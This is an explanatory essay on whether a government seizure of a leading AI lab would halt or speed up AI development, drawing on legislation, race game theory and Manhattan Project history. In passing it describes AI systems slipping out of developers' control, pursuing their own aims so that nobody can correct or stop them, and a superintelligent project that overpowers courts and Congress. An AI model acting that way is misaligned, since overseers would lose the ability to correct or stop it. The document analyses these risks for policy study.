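# Would a government takeover of a leading AI project halt it or accelerate it?

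## What would a government takeover be, and what would count as a halt?

A government takes over an AI project when it starts making the decisions about it: what to train, who may use the result, and whether to continue. Ownership may or may not change hands. Some people who fear advanced AI want a takeover because they think a government could stop a project that its own managers would not. Their critics expect a state that controlled the most powerful technology of its time to keep developing it, in secret and in competition with a rival, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Both camps use the word "nationalization", but a change of owner does not by itself determine whether the work continues.

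The leading AI projects belong to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training a model takes enormous computing power, or compute, which comes from data centers full of specialized chips. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other chips without the lab's help. A model can therefore stay in use after a government closes the lab, as long as a copy of the weights survives elsewhere, and a government that takes the weights can keep using the model without the company.

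Much of the worry about a runaway project concerns AI that does AI research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at the research, capability could grow very fast. This is called an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes this feedback loop as one potential path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms human experts at every kind of mental work. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to stop short of building superintelligence. During an intelligence explosion, a project might improve faster than its managers could check it, or slip out of their control.

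In 2026 the labs began to treat this as a near-term problem. That June, Anthropic published an essay on how AI models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. It had already withheld its most capable model, Mythos, from general release because of the model's hacking ability, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay published that month in The Cairo Review. The Cairo Review essay said that self-improvement might be less than a year away and that no framework existed for dealing with it.

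### Forms of takeover, from weakest to strongest

Governments have many ways to take decisions away from a lab, and few of them involve buying or seizing it. Soft nationalization is the usual name for the gradual version: growing government control over privately owned labs through contracts, access rules, security requirements and orders. The term rests on the observation that ownership and control come apart. A government that wants to test models before release, or to keep them out of a rival's hands, can get both without holding a single share. In rough order of strength, the forms are:

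1. Access and reporting rules. The lab must tell the government what it is training and let officials test the result. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, to make developers share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Rules of this kind can shade into something stronger. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill with the number S. 2938, the Energy Department could require a lab to hand over a model's weights, which is to say the model.

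2. Orders about release. The government decides whether people outside the lab may use a model, as Washington did in June 2026 when it had Anthropic restrict access to a new one for a time. The lab can still train successors and use them in-house.

3. Equity stakes. The government becomes a part-owner. President Trump spoke warmly of a public partnership in the AI companies in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed news that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a figure of 5 percent for each leading company.

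4. Conservatorship. Government-appointed managers run a troubled firm in order to preserve it as a working business, as they did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from 2008.

5. Seizure of one lab. The government takes the weights, the chips, the buildings and the contracts. It does not automatically get the researchers, who can resign.

6. A centralized project. A single state-directed program pools the staff and compute of several labs. People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" often have something like this in mind.

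This ranking is only rough. A 5 percent government stake would probably change fewer of the lab's decisions than a release order would, even though it looks like a bigger step towards nationalization. Unless the shares carried a veto, the government would profit from the lab's growth but have little say over what the lab trained.

The Cairo Review expects US government control over AI to increase in stages. The government first gains visibility through reporting, testing and the disclosure of large clusters. It then gains a say over risky deployments and any release of weights, a stage called conditional permission. In a later stage, called operational integration, labs run classified development work, depend on defense contracts and get priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail or a crisis strikes. Four developments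 could push Washington toward more control: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. At least two of these, military dependence and a Chinese breakthrough, would give a government reasons to want more AI rather than less.

There are practical reasons to expect government control to grow slowly. The labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, and a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could answer quickly. The Cairo Review concedes, however, that a sudden jump in capability could change the political calculation. The forecast of gradual, partial control is therefore weakest after such a jump, which is when someone would want to seize a lab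 and stop it.

Beijing has less need to seize private AI labs because it can already steer them through licensing, party channels, state procurement and the allocation of compute. The Cairo Review predicts that in a crisis it would tighten these controls before expropriating anyone. Seizing a lab outright could also drive away the engineers who make it valuable. The Chinese state could therefore take control of a project's decisions without changing who owns it.

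### What a halt would have to stop

A halt to a runaway project means an end to the training and internal use of more capable models. Blocking public access alone would not stop an intelligence explosion, which would take place inside the lab, where models do research for their makers. S. 2938, for example, would forbid a lab to "deploy" an advanced system if it does not cooperate with government testing, but the bill defines deployment as giving access to the system outside the developer's custody. An uncooperative lab would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but it could pay them and keep training, since the bill does not ban training.

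Halt authority is the legal power to order a project to stop, and operating authority is the legal power to run it and set its goals. A regulator can have halt authority without operating authority. A government that seizes a lab normally acquires both, and must then choose which to use.

A takeover could halt work at the seized lab alone, at the country's frontier (the most advanced work anywhere in that country), or at the world's frontier. Barnett and Scher use "Halt" only for the widest of these, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems that would last until the field had good grounds for thinking it could resume without catastrophe. They think that might take decades. Advocates of seizing a single lab are asking for something far smaller, which may not bring a global moratorium any closer.

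Suppose that an American lab, A, is three months ahead of an American competitor, B, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab, C. The government seizes A and immediately shuts down its training. B then hires many of A's researchers and buys the chips that A had on order. After three months B has matched A's last model, and from then on it improves faster than A ever did, because it has much of both labs' staff and compute. The Chinese government sees the seizure, suspects a military program, and gives C money and chips that it would not otherwise have had. The seizure has halted A, but after a three-month lull the American frontier and the world's frontier are both moving faster than before.

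The numbers are invented, and the story could go differently. A seizure might frighten B's investors, or B might slow down to avoid being seized too. The government could also order B to stop. The American frontier would then stand still, and the world's frontier would not move again until C had closed its nine-month gap, which it could do sooner with Beijing's help. Or officials could move A's weights into a centralized project, where even the seized lab's work would continue. The example does show that "the government shut down the leading lab" and "AI development slowed" are separate claims, and that evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

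### Takeover as a race and takeover as prevention

In the best-known forecast of a takeover, the government would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across all mental tasks, rather than halt its development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the forecast in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the ironic quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not have to literally nationalize the labs. They might have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture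 with the cloud companies. His main claim was a prediction rather than a recommendation that officials would not leave superintelligence to startups once they grasped its military value.

Aschenbrenner's argument is partly about safety. He wrote that competition could push private labs to rush through an intelligence explosion, whereas a coordinated effort could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. In one scenario he described, tests show warning signs and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, but then news arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He did not say what the project's leaders should do, and he was not confident that a government would handle it well. But in Situational Awareness the first task of whoever runs the project is "to build AGI, and to build it fast", so a pause would be a tactic within a race.

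The same idea reached Congress in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of economic ties with China, opened its list of 32 recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members voted for the report. The proposed means were milder than the name suggests: multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", the top priority class in the system that lets suppliers fill defense orders first. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with the companies and that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. His priority was that the United States be the first mover. The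 plan is near the bottom of the scale of takeovers, since the labs would keep their owners and make most of their own decisions. Its purpose was still entirely to accelerate AI development, so the degree of government control is a poor guide to whether a government will speed up the work or slow it down.

The commission's critics mostly objected to how the project would be run. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, warned that a secret, military-led effort would lose public trust and feed a race with China that the United States might not win. Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They preferred an open, civilian program modeled on the Apollo moon landings. They noted that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had each consumed about 0.4 percent of US output a year, roughly $100 billion in today's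 terms. Their program would also aim to build AGI. It would spend heavily on safety research, expand energy supply, and fund new routes to AGI.

There is less official material on takeover as a means of prevention. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up an Energy Department program to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The last of the program's eight duties is to draw up options for the government in case superintelligence looks likely to arrive. These options include "potential nationalization", and their stated purpose is "preventing or managing" the technology's development. The clause gives nobody the power to seize anything. "Preventing" superintelligence means a halt, but "managing" its development could mean a state-run project to build it.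 The Cairo Review found the same nationalization wording in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and read it as an early sign of contingency planning, with no immediate policy behind it.

Barnett and Scher treat the two ideas as rival scenarios, a US National Project and a global Halt. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under the project and low under the halt, but these are the judgments of two researchers who openly favor a halt. They also note that much of the preparation overlaps. Keeping AI technology from spreading and finding out what other actors' systems can do would serve either purpose, so a government could do much of the preparation for a takeover before deciding whether to use it to advance AI or halt it.

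By early December 2026 no government had nationalized a frontier lab. The Cairo Review judged in June that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, though soft nationalization was under way. Proposals for public stakes had still not produced results that autumn, as Hornstein noted in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. On October 30 the journalist Spencer Ackerman was still arguing for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which called AI a weapon of mass destruction that could not be left to oligarchs. Readers took this for a bailout plan, and three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare".

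## Why might a government that seized a project to stop it keep it running?

If officials seized the leading lab because they feared what it was building, and immediately shut down its training runs, they would still hold the weights, the chips and perhaps some of the staff. They could restart the work at any time, so they would have to keep deciding not to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A government can sincerely promise to stop and still have reasons to break that promise later, and nothing forces it or its successors to keep it.

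A halt is more fragile than a project to build something. One determined administration can train a more capable model, and its successors cannot easily undo that. A halt lasts only if every later administration keeps it in place, and Barnett and Scher's global halt might need to last decades. If the chance of a reversal were 10 percent a year, a made-up figure, a halt would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty.

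A new president might restart the project because they think the danger is exaggerated or because they campaigned on beating China. Intelligence agencies might also prompt a restart by reporting that a Chinese lab has matched the seized model. Some reversals would be sensible, for instance if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems. Officials could make a restart harder by deleting the weights and selling the chips, but safety researchers would want to study the model, and military planners would want to keep it in case a rival did not stop. Granting either request would leave the project easy to resume. Work can also outlast its original purpose. The Manhattan Project, for example, carried on after the German threat had gone.

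### A rule for continuing or stopping

Even cautious officials might restart the work, because they may fear a rival more than they fear losing control of AI. Let c be the chance that continuing ends in loss of control, meaning that AI systems pursue aims of their own and nobody can correct or stop them. Let r be the added chance that stopping lets a rival gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. If officials think the two outcomes are equally bad and want to minimize expected harm, they will continue whenever c is less than r.

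If c = 0.1 and r = 0.3 (invented numbers), the expected loss is 0.1L from continuing and 0.3L from stopping, so officials who see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe carry on anyway. If the state and its rival then agree to stop, with inspections good enough to cut r to 0.05, the expected loss from stopping falls to half that of continuing, and the state stops even though the technology is as dangerous as before. If spies later report that the rival is cheating and r rises to 0.15, the officials restart the project, although their estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

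*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a similar example. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but also a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. China's doing so would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers those outcomes equally bad, and cares above all about its own survival, would go ahead.

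People who reject that conclusion usually reject the assumption that the two losses are equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test burning up the atmosphere. If officials count loss of control as k times as bad as a rival's victory, they continue only when k × c is less than r. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.3, they would stop if k were more than 3. A value above 3 does not seem extreme, since people might one day recover from foreign domination, but not from extinction.

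The rule treats c as fixed, although a hurried project is more dangerous than a slow one. It covers only stopping and continuing, when a government could also slow the project down. It also leaves out the chance that a rival would sabotage or attack the project, which is a reason to stop, and the cures and economic growth that AI might bring, which are a reason to continue. No one can measure c or r, so officials would have to rely on estimates, many of them from people who work on the project.

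Those estimates may well favor continuing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers with no concrete experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, and so to underestimate the risk of losing control. Policymakers can more easily believe in a rival's data centers, which satellites can photograph.

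### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman do not think a state should accept the choice as the rule presents it. They grant two assumptions that people who favor a race usually make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would threaten the survival of the state that entered it.

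War is one danger. If superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, China would have as much reason to fear an American project as the United States would have to fear a Chinese one, and it might attack before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack, and find a problem with each. China might not grasp the stakes, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that would be hard at the necessary scale. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

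The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A lead is decisive only if the leader's AI improves faster than others can copy it, and improvement that fast leaves researchers the least time to develop methods of control. An official who thinks r in the simple rule is high because superintelligence would be overwhelming should raise c for the same reason.

Katzke and Futerman also worry that whoever controlled a system that could defeat China's armed forces could probably overpower Congress and the courts. A private lab poses this danger too, but a takeover would give the system to people who already command an army.

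Supporters of a race can accept all this and still say that restraint is hopeless, because each side will race whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the racers' view with the payoffs below. The players are the United States and China, the American payoff comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

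| Prisoner's dilemma | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If China continues, the United States gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. The United States does better by continuing either way, and so does China, so both continue and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had stopped.

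Katzke and Futerman think that a trust dilemma is the better model. Their illustrative payoffs are:

| Trust dilemma | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States still does better by continuing if China continues, but much better by stopping if China stops. Each side would race only because it expected the other to. Let q be the chance that China stops. The United States' expected payoff is 10q if it stops and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, if it continues, so it should stop if q is more than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the United States would continue even if it were certain that China had stopped.

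The one-in-nine figure depends on the large payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the United States would need to think China was more likely than not to stop.

A more basic objection is that the 2 a state gets by racing alone may be lower than its leaders would put it. Katzke and Futerman make it low because the state might provoke a war, lose control of its AI or ruin its own democracy. But its leaders may trust their scientists to keep control, expect enormous economic growth, and see the concentration of power as a benefit because they would hold that power. If the 2 becomes a 12 for both countries, the table is a prisoner's dilemma again. Americans and Chinese could both be better off under mutual restraint while both governments still preferred to defect. Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma therefore depends partly on what a small number of leaders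 want and believe, which a payoff table cannot establish.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma by revising its payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because AI might give a decisive advantage only to a state that was very far ahead, and a rival could close the gap by stealing model weights. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

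On the revised numbers, racing ties with stopping if the rival stops and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race. The case for restraint therefore depends on two further claims by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as shared safety techniques, and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Officials who had just seized a lab in a crisis might well believe they were in that position.

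Their argument about safety research applies more directly to a seized project. Much of that research is testing models for dangerous abilities, and the tests are of little use to people who cannot stop when a model fails. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each model, or to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it. A government that kept a seized project running "for safety research" would lose much of the benefit if it also kept pace with a rival.

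Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, r is smaller, and stopping less risky, than many American officials suppose. But officials act on their own estimate of r. The same paper quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

An agreement would lower r only if each side could check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because training a superintelligence would take huge data centers, which are hard to hide. They also think inspectors could tell such a project apart from ordinary commercial AI, which seems doubtful because commercial models improve step by step on the same kinds of chips, and nobody knows which step would lead to superintelligence. A government could also hide a data center inside a steelworks that already draws a great deal of power. Katzke and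 Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less compute. After a seizure, the rival would also have to believe that a government holding the weights and chips in a guarded building was not using them.

### Agencies, careers and money

In practice, the decision would involve agencies and officials with their own interests, although the discussion so far has treated the state as a single actor with a single aim.

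Agencies come to rely on tools that work. In June 2026 the White House ordered national security agencies to speed up their use of advanced commercial models, Asianet Newsable reported. An agency that has rebuilt its intelligence analysis or cyber defense around a model will resist losing it. The agency could keep that model if the government halted only work on more capable ones, but it would probably want the next model too, especially if it thought foreign hackers were getting better tools.

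Career interests also favor continuing. The director of a large state project has a staff, a budget and standing in Washington, and would lose most of this by recommending a halt. Whoever decided to stop would also be blamed if China then pulled ahead, while nobody would ask the director to account for the risk of continuing if nothing went wrong.

The government might also continue because of the money already spent. That money should not affect the decision, since stopping wouldn't recover it, but people often reason otherwise. A politician who had asked Congress for hundreds of billions of dollars would be reluctant to announce that the data centers would stand idle. A similar but sound argument for continuing is that once the data centers exist, the next training run is much cheaper than the first.

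The equity stakes that politicians and AI companies discussed in June and July 2026 would also give the government an interest in the companies' revenue. President Trump said that his public partnership would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) concluded that the government would then have a financial reason to help the companies grow. The 5 percent that OpenAI floated would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its latest valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026).

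OpenAI was discussing the stake while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models, which made the conflict of interest plain. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a shareholding would give the government a "vested interest" in such decisions, though the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Senator Angus King of Maine raised the same objection, asking whether a government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned.

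The $42.6 billion would probably not decide the matter by itself, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year and a president who really expected a catastrophe would not hesitate over that sum. The government would have a stronger reason to keep the project running if the money reached voters. In June the White House had not said how much it wanted to own or how it would use its stake, as Fortune (2026) reported, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting the equity towards Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Millions of families would then lose money if a halt sank the companies' shares.

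Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on June 18, would give the government a much larger financial interest in keeping AI projects running, and also much more power to stop them. It would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. A commission of seven would vote the shares and could block company decisions, and Sanders said that the public must be able to "slow it down". But if a halt cut the companies' value in half, a 5 percent dividend would shrink to about $500 a person, and the commissioners would have to defend the loss. The transfer might never happen, because companies or their shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service warned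 in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*.

None of these stakes existed by the autumn, so the best evidence comes from chipmakers. The government took 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025. It also gave up its rights to claw back money and share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant to the company, according to Fortune (2026), which reduced its leverage. Accounts in the president's name began buying Intel stock the following March. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in return for export licenses, as Tom's Hardware reported. Export controls exist to keep such chips from a rival, so the government earned money by relaxing a security measure. That is closer than the Intel stake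 to what critics of a takeover fear.

### Why a state might stop where a company would not

A government that wants to stop does have some advantages over a company, because it doesn't depend on sales. A lab that pauses for two years still has to pay for its researchers and data centers while its customers leave for competitors, and its managers may reasonably doubt that it would survive. A government can pay for an idle project out of taxes, or close it and absorb the loss.

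Governments also have strong reasons to fear the technology. Losing control of it could destroy the state along with everyone else, and defense ministries plan against national destruction. Success could be nearly as threatening to officials outside the project. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, warns that Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency that controlled superintelligence and that courts could not enforce their rulings against it. Legislators, judges and generals therefore have selfish reasons to want such a project stopped, and Congress can cut off its funds, but they would have to find out in time what the project was doing.

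A government's greatest advantage is that it can outlaw domestic competition. Suppose that a lab's managers see a 0.2 chance of losing control of their own system. They also think that stopping would add 0.5 to the chance that a less careful developer builds one first, which they consider just as bad. Because this added risk, r, is greater than 0.2, they continue. Now suppose that 0.35 of r comes from other American labs and only 0.15 from China. If a government seizes the lab and orders the others to stop, r falls to 0.15, which is below 0.2, so by the same rule the government stops. These numbers are again invented, but the reasoning holds as long as most of the competition is domestic and the government can enforce its order.

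A government can also try to reduce the remaining 0.15. It can negotiate with Beijing and offer inspections, which no company can do on its country's behalf, and it would have more time to reach a deal if pooling the labs' chips lengthened the American lead. Without a deal, the Chinese labs would catch up. Once r rose above 0.2, the officials who had stopped the project would have the same reason to restart it that the company's managers had to keep it running.

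## Why did the Manhattan Project continue after the German threat had gone?

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its secret program to build an atomic bomb, because it feared Germany would build one first. In late 1944 American investigators found strong evidence that Germany would not have a bomb, and less than nine months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Critics of a takeover expect an AI project to continue in the same way after its original purpose is gone. The history partly supports them, but the men in charge had found other reasons to build the bomb well before the German threat ended, and none of them had taken over the work in order to halt it.

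### The Army takes over

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler saw that fission might make a bomb possible and that Germany had a head start. Albert Einstein passed on their warning to President Roosevelt in a letter of August 1939. Robert Furman, the Manhattan Project's head of foreign intelligence, said the project "was built on fear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

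For two years the government did little more than pay for research. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime science, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to come back to him before starting production, which gave the president a clear chance to say no. Two months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. When Bush reported in March 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944, Roosevelt answered that time was "very much of the essence", according to the Energy Department's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010).

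The Army took over the project in the summer of 1942. Its Corps of Engineers got about $54 million of the budget proposed for 1943 and control of engineering, procurement and the choice of sites. The civilian scientists kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million. General Leslie Groves commanded the whole project from September 1942, and he judged every decision by whether it would produce a bomb in time for the war. The Army could make the decisions without buying the universities or the companies, since DuPont and others worked for it under contract. The scientists who had led the work now had a supporting role in a huge construction job.

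The project soon exceeded its cost estimates. In November 1941, a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium for bombs would cost $50 million to $100 million. By the end of 1945, the two main separation plants, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had cost about $990 million. By mid-1944, the whole project was spending $100 million a month, more than the Army and the scientists together had expected to spend in all of 1943. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, and Gosling compares its plant and payroll to those of the American car industry.

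Germany had more or less given up on nuclear weapons before the Army set up its Manhattan district in August 1942. German physicists had become pessimistic about any sort of nuclear weapon by mid-1941, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates Hitler's decision against a full program to June 1942. Belfield concludes that the American race was a mistake, which may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, though that figure is a guess. Officials in 1942 had no way of knowing what the Germans had decided, but they had a much better idea by the end of 1944.

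### What the Alsos mission found

In late 1943 the Army sent a small intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far German scientists had got. Its chief scientist from May 1944 was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who understood fission but knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not have revealed anything about it if the Germans had captured him. Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence recounts that Goudsmit described himself as "expendable".

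In Paris in August 1944, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie told the mission that the Germans were not close to a bomb, but Goudsmit later concluded that Joliot-Curie knew nothing about what was happening in Germany. The breakthrough came in November at the University of Strasbourg, where the Nazis had installed several leading physicists. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists would not talk, but their papers showed that Germany had not begun to separate uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Goudsmit later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

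The Department of Energy's account is more cautious. It calls the Strasbourg evidence strong but says the last fears of a Nazi bomb ended only in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium. A careful general could have defended continuing through the winter, because papers from one university could not rule out a hidden plant elsewhere. That defense no longer held by late April, almost three months before the first American test.

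Few people heard the news. Houghton found that Boris Pash, the mission's commander, had persuaded General Eisenhower's staff to keep atomic matters away from the committee that handled other scientific intelligence. In Italy, Pash also had permission to send atomic reports without leaving copies at headquarters. These arrangements protected the secret of the American bomb, but they also meant that evidence about whether the bomb was still necessary went to Groves's organization, which was building it. The news did reach some scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, and one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left.

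The work then sped up. That winter Groves proposed another uranium plant and an extension to an existing one, both to be finished in February 1946 so they could contribute to the war against Japan. Jones (1985) writes in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, that the tempo of preparations for the first test "increased dramatically" in 1945. On May 7, the day Germany surrendered, the test team set off a rehearsal blast of 100 tons of ordinary explosive. In early July J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, proposed holding the nuclear test on the 17th. Groves objected that Washington needed it sooner, because the Allied leaders' conference at Potsdam was to open on the 16th. The test took place in the New Mexico desert on the morning of the 16th, and the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki followed on August 6 and 9. Gosling estimates that the attacks had killed about 210,000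 people by the beginning of 1946.

Spending is a poor guide to this change of pace. A graph in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows that costs and staff numbers both peaked in 1944. This was probably because most of the construction was over, and both fell fast only after the war.

Belfield advises people who think they are in an AI race to make sure that the race is real. The Alsos mission tried to find out whether Germany was really racing to build an atomic bomb, and it largely succeeded. But nobody had decided in advance what the government would do if Germany wasn't.

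### Why the leaders carried on

The war with Japan is the best-documented reason the project continued. The committee that supervised Groves discussed targets as early as May 1943, and thought the best one would be the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. That September the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the Air Force intended for the Pacific. In August 1944, still before Strasbourg, Groves and General Marshall, the Army chief of staff, acknowledged that Germany might surrender before any bomb was ready, which would leave Japan as the probable target. In a memorandum to Secretary of War Henry Stimson on April 23, 1945, Groves went further and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

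Groves himself was still warning of a German atomic weapon in the summer of 1944, so "always" is an overstatement. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use against Japan. Many of the scientists had joined for the deterrent, and by the end of 1944 the project seemed to them to have outlived its purpose. Its managers, however, had been planning for a different purpose for more than a year. By the time of the test, Wellerstein told Scientific American in *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the leaders were set on the idea of stopping Japan with a show of destruction.

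The documents also show officials considering the Soviet Union, but mostly in deciding what to do with the bomb after the war. Bush and James Conant, his deputy, warned Stimson in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most and that an arms race might follow. They wanted an international agreement to prevent it. On May 31, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should try to keep its lead in case relations between the powers got worse. A week later Stimson and President Truman discussed what concessions they might get from Moscow in return for technical information. Groves testified in 1954 that he had run the project on the assumption that Russia was the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge, but by then he had lived through years of the Cold War. The documents from the time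 are better evidence for why the government kept the program after August 1945 than for why it continued the program the previous winter.

One striking document supports the explanation that officials feared Congress. On March 3, 1945, James Byrnes, who directed the wartime economy, wrote to Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. He added that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit it has failed, and suggested a review by outside scientists. Stimson thought the idea silly and eased Roosevelt's worries by listing the distinguished people involved. The memorandum shows that a senior official felt pressure to justify the money. It does not show that this pressure determined what officials did, and Byrnes was proposing a check on the project. But he wanted the reviewers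 to judge whether the bomb would work, and did not raise the question of whether the United States still needed it.

Compartmentation, the rule that people learn only what their own job requires, explains the silence of subordinates better than the decisions of superiors such as Groves and Stimson, who knew the project's purpose. Most of the workforce did not know what they were making. Scientific American reports that Congress, apart from one or two senators, knew nothing useful either. Truman was not told the details as vice president, and when he became president in April 1945 he got his full briefing from Stimson, with Groves present for part of it. The change of president might have been a natural time to reconsider the project, but only the people running it could tell Truman about it.

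Finally, nobody had the job of asking whether to stop. The Top Policy Group set broad policy and the Military Policy Committee supervised Groves. The Interim Committee was asked to recommend how to use the weapon in wartime and what to do about atomic energy afterwards, so it assumed there would be a weapon. Its members talked over lunch about a harmless demonstration for the Japanese and rejected it, partly because the bomb might fail. Scientists in Chicago protested that summer in the Franck Report and Leo Szilard's petition, but they too were mainly arguing about the bomb's use.

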